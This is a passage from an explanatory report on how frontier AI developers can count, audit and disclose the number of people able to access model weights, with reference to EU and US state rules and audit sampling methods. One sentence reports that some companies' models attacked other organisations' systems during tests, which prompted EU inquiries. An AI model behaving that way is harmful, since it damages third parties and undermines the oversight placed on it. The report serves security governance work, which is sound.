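The order of the paragraph matters because people will quote its first sentence. A developer that opened with the 70 employees who need approval would give a very different impression with the same facts.

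Compare this with a claim such as "access is limited to a small number of staff". It supplies none of the seven items. "Access" could mean permission to open one folder, "staff" could leave out everyone at the cloud companies, and "small" could mean 25 or 860. If the invented developer had the 25 people in row B in mind, an accurate version would be:

> On 1 October 2026, 25 of our 3,000 employees had permission to read and decrypt the stored file of our most capable model, each with a colleague's approval. Another 835 could request that permission or had some other route to the weights.

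The second sentence removes most of the reassurance in the first, which may be why a developer would prefer the vague claim. A developer that can't fill in an item should write "unknown" rather than leave it blank, so that readers know which question to ask next.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules on frontier models in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois explicitly requires a developer to publish a headcount. The EU's rules come closest to requiring an internal one.

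The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. One of its security measures is "limiting the number of people who have non-hardened interface-access to model parameters", where "parameters" means weights. The Code sets no numerical limit, and its glossary doesn't define "non-hardened".

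The neighbouring measures suggest that an interface becomes hardened through a security review and methods such as limits on output. Under a generous reading, the invented developer could limit the output of its research cluster and stop counting the 600 people who run their own code there, even though they could still read the weights. A stricter reading, closer to RAND's, would exclude from the count only people whose interface is limited to reviewed functions. A signatory should state which reading it uses.

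Other measures in the Code call for most of the records that a count needs:

- a secure internal registry of every device and location where the weights are stored
- explicit authorisation for each person and program with access to the weights, rechecked at least every six months
- physical access to data centres for "required personnel only"
- background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access" to the weights, or to the systems that manage that access

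The measure on background checks is the broadest. Its phrase "might reasonably obtain" seems to cover administrators who could grant themselves access but wouldn't appear on a list of authorised people. A signatory has to identify everyone the measure covers before it can check them, so it should already have something close to a count of effective access for its own workforce. The measure doesn't cover a cloud company's employees.

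These measures apply until the developer makes the weights public or deletes them, but the security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains why in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

American state laws are less specific. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places its fullest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers insiders, but a company might comply by saying only that "a small number of staff" have access.

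The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words about weights but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them, so a vague sentence would be harder to defend there. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's wording on weights and requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license organisations to do similar audits.

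| Rules | On people with access to weights | Independent check | Who sees the unredacted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Limit the number with non-hardened access; recheck permissions every six months | Security reviews, if internal expertise is inadequate | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Describe protection against insiders and outsiders | Not required | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe the same in detail | Not required | The developer |
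| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Every year from 2028 | The auditor |

Illinois's audit covers whether a company complies with the law, which requires it to follow its own framework. The auditor therefore has something definite to test if the framework contains a count, or a promise to keep the count below some number, but little to check if it contains only "access is limited".

All three state laws also prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the invented developer's framework repeated its announcement that nobody acting alone could download the weights, a regulator could argue that the claim was misleading, and the developer could reply that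 it was literally true. Using the seven-item statement instead would avoid this dispute.

The rules also differ on stolen weights. Under the EU Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving theft of its weights within five days of learning that its model was involved. The state laws treat unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury. Five days is little time to work out who had access, so it helps to have the list ready.

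### What the European Commission has asked for

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

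One set of requests concerned safety and security, including the protection of models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". That is broad enough to include a question about how many people can access the weights, though the first letters may not have contained one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests to Euractiv without naming the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

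Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that by 12 October the Commission was publicly pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for answers about the risks of their models, after those models attacked other organisations' systems during tests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that inadequate safeguards can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

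Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request but can face fines if they answer misleadingly. For general-purpose models, each request has to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer asked about everyone who could reach the weights would therefore risk a fine if it gave only its list of authorised people.

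### How a reviewer can check the count

The reviewer should not report to the people whose access is being counted. Under the EU Code, a signatory assigns four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Executives who run activities such as research have ownership, while somebody like the head of internal audit handles assurance and reports to the board or a similar body on whether the controls are adequate. Checking a headcount fits naturally under assurance, whether an internal auditor or an outside firm does it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, includes a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

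The reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Pick a past date, ask for the permissions as they stood that day, and watch somebody run the export.
2. Compare the developer's registry of copies with the storage locations and machines in the export.
3. Match every account in the export to the staff list, the vendors' lists or a service account with a known owner. Anything left over may belong to a former employee, a shared login or a vendor's worker whom nobody counted.
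4. Recalculate the total, including people who could get access through a chain of permissions, and compare it with the developer's figure.
5. Test some of the people on the list.
6. Draw a random sample of people said to have no access and look for a route for each.
7. Trace every surprise to its cause, then find everybody else affected by the same cause.

The first four steps check the arithmetic and the records. They would find an engineer whom the developer forgot to add, but not one who has access through a route missing from the export, such as a copy of the weights in an unregistered folder. The last three steps check for missing routes.

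For step 5, the developer can create a dummy file of random numbers and protect it exactly as it protects the weights. The reviewer then picks some of the 70 employees who supposedly need approval and asks each to open the file without approval. A single success shows that the rule has a gap. The reviewer should also check some of the 790, because a list can also be too long. As with the planted requests, 30 clean results would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent.

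### How many people to sample

The hypothetical developer has 3,000 − 860 = 2,140 employees who supposedly have no route to the weights. Suppose the reviewer draws 60 of them at random, examines each one's permissions, machines and code rights, and finds no route for any of them.

The developer could still have missed some people. If 5 per cent of the 2,140 did have a route, each person drawn would have a 95 per cent chance of not having one, and the chance of drawing 60 such people in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so the developer could have missed up to about 5 per cent, or roughly 107 people.

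A shortcut is to divide three by the sample size, which gives 3 / 60 = 5 per cent here. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, or about 21 people, the reviewer needs about 300 clean results. About 280 would be enough here, because the sample would be a sizeable share of the 2,140.

| Clean results | Share that could still have a route | People | Highest plausible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% | 107 | 967 |
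| 300 | About 1% | 21 | 881 |

Checking 60 random people who are not on the developer's list is enough to catch a large mistake. If the developer had left off all 510 people whose only route to the weights is running code beside them, those people would make up about a fifth of everyone not on the list, and the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

If the reviewer does find a route, the useful response is to ask why the developer missed that person. Just adding one name to the list would be wrong, because one person in 60 is consistent with as many as 164 in the whole group. If the cause is an old script that 40 people can edit, all 40 need checking, and the reviewer should then draw a new sample.

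These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every route. A reviewer who would spot only half of them has to double the limit, to about 214 missed people after 60 clean results. Reviewers may miss some routes because the ones a developer overlooked are probably hard to see. The reviewer can measure this by asking the developer to give a few volunteers a hidden route each, then counting how many of those routes the review finds.

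With a purely random sample, the reviewer also spends much of the effort checking people who are unlikely to have access, such as lawyers and recruiters. Suppose 500 of the 2,140 are engineers or other technical staff. Checking 60 of them and finding no one the count missed would limit the number missed in that group to about 25. The reviewer should still check some of the other 1,640, because someone who moves from engineering to sales may keep an old permission.

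The reviewer usually can't sample a cloud company's staff this way, but the provider's own auditor could do the same comparison and report the result. Otherwise, the statement should label the 400 as the providers' own figure.

### How a count can flatter the developer

Moving people to temporary access is one of several ways to report a lower number without removing anyone's route to the weights. Each produces a literally true statement.

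| Method | Example | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the asset | Count people who can reach the finished file and leave out late checkpoints and evaluation copies | The registry lists more copies than the count covers |
| Moving rights to software | Take read permission from 25 researchers and give it to a job whose code they can edit | The human count falls while the service accounts gain rights, and the same people control the code |
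| Counting roles instead of people | Report "three roles have access" when 25 people hold them | The figure stays the same after a team doubles in size |
| Choosing the date | Count on a public holiday, when few temporary grants are active | The access log shows a much higher figure in the weeks before and after |

The people responsible may not intend to deceive anyone. A team that has to cut the number by the end of the quarter will naturally start with the easiest changes, and these are easier than building a restricted interface.

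A reviewer can catch several of these methods at once by applying the previous quarter's definition to the current quarter's data. Suppose the invented developer reports a fall from 860 to 500, but the old definition gives 850. Only 10 of the 360 people have lost access, and the other 350 dropped out of the count because the definition changed. This is a good reason to keep publishing the old figure for a while whenever the definition changes. The test doesn't check the choice of date, so the reviewer should pick the date instead of the developer.

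### Whether to publish the number

The most serious objection to publishing the count is that it could help attackers. A thief who learns that 790 people can act alone knows that compromising any one of their accounts is enough. A breakdown by route or cloud provider would be worse, because it would show where the developer is weakest.

Publishing the total alone probably reveals little, because an attacker able to steal a frontier model can already find many of the developer's engineers from their public profiles and will assume that some of them have access. A very small total may be more sensitive than a large one. If only four people can copy the weights, an attacker who learns this will know that it is worth finding out who they are. The developer could instead publish "fewer than 20", which shows good security without giving the exact number.

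A second objection is that publishing the count encourages gaming, because companies have a reason to improve a number that investors and regulators watch. They might take access away from the people with the least influence, such as safety researchers who study a model's internal workings, and leave it with infrastructure teams whose access carries more risk. This is a real problem, and a reviewer can't fully prevent it. But vague claims can be gamed too, since a company can keep saying "a small number of staff" however its access changes.

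The third objection is that readers will compare companies anyway, and a developer that searches thoroughly for accidental routes will look worse than a careless one. Printing the reviewer's result beside the count would help. The thorough developer could add that at most about 21 more employees were likely to have a route, while the careless one would have to admit that nobody had checked.

The case for publishing the count is that outsiders currently can't judge claims that depend on it. By December 2025, 11 of the 12 published frontier safety policies covered the security of model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that companies' frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

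In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders was dubious because it probably covered many people, any of whom an attacker might hack. That argument is strong if the exclusion covers 2,000 people and much weaker if it covers 20. Without a published figure, Stein-Perlman had to guess, as Habryka and Karnofsky did a few months later.

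Confidential disclosure is a compromise. Under the EU Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its full report on a model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. It also publishes a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can omit details that would weaken security. In Illinois, the auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

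Both arrangements have limits. The company pays the Illinois auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. State officials receive the redacted report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. The AI Office sees more than state officials do, but the public still has to trust that it asked the right questions.

A developer could sensibly publish the total, the number who can act alone, the definition, the date and the result of the review, rounding any figure small enough to identify individuals. It would give the names and the breakdown by route and provider only to the auditor or regulator. For the invented developer, the public version might be "about 860 employees, of whom about 790 can act alone; an independent reviewer checked 300 others and found no route to the weights".
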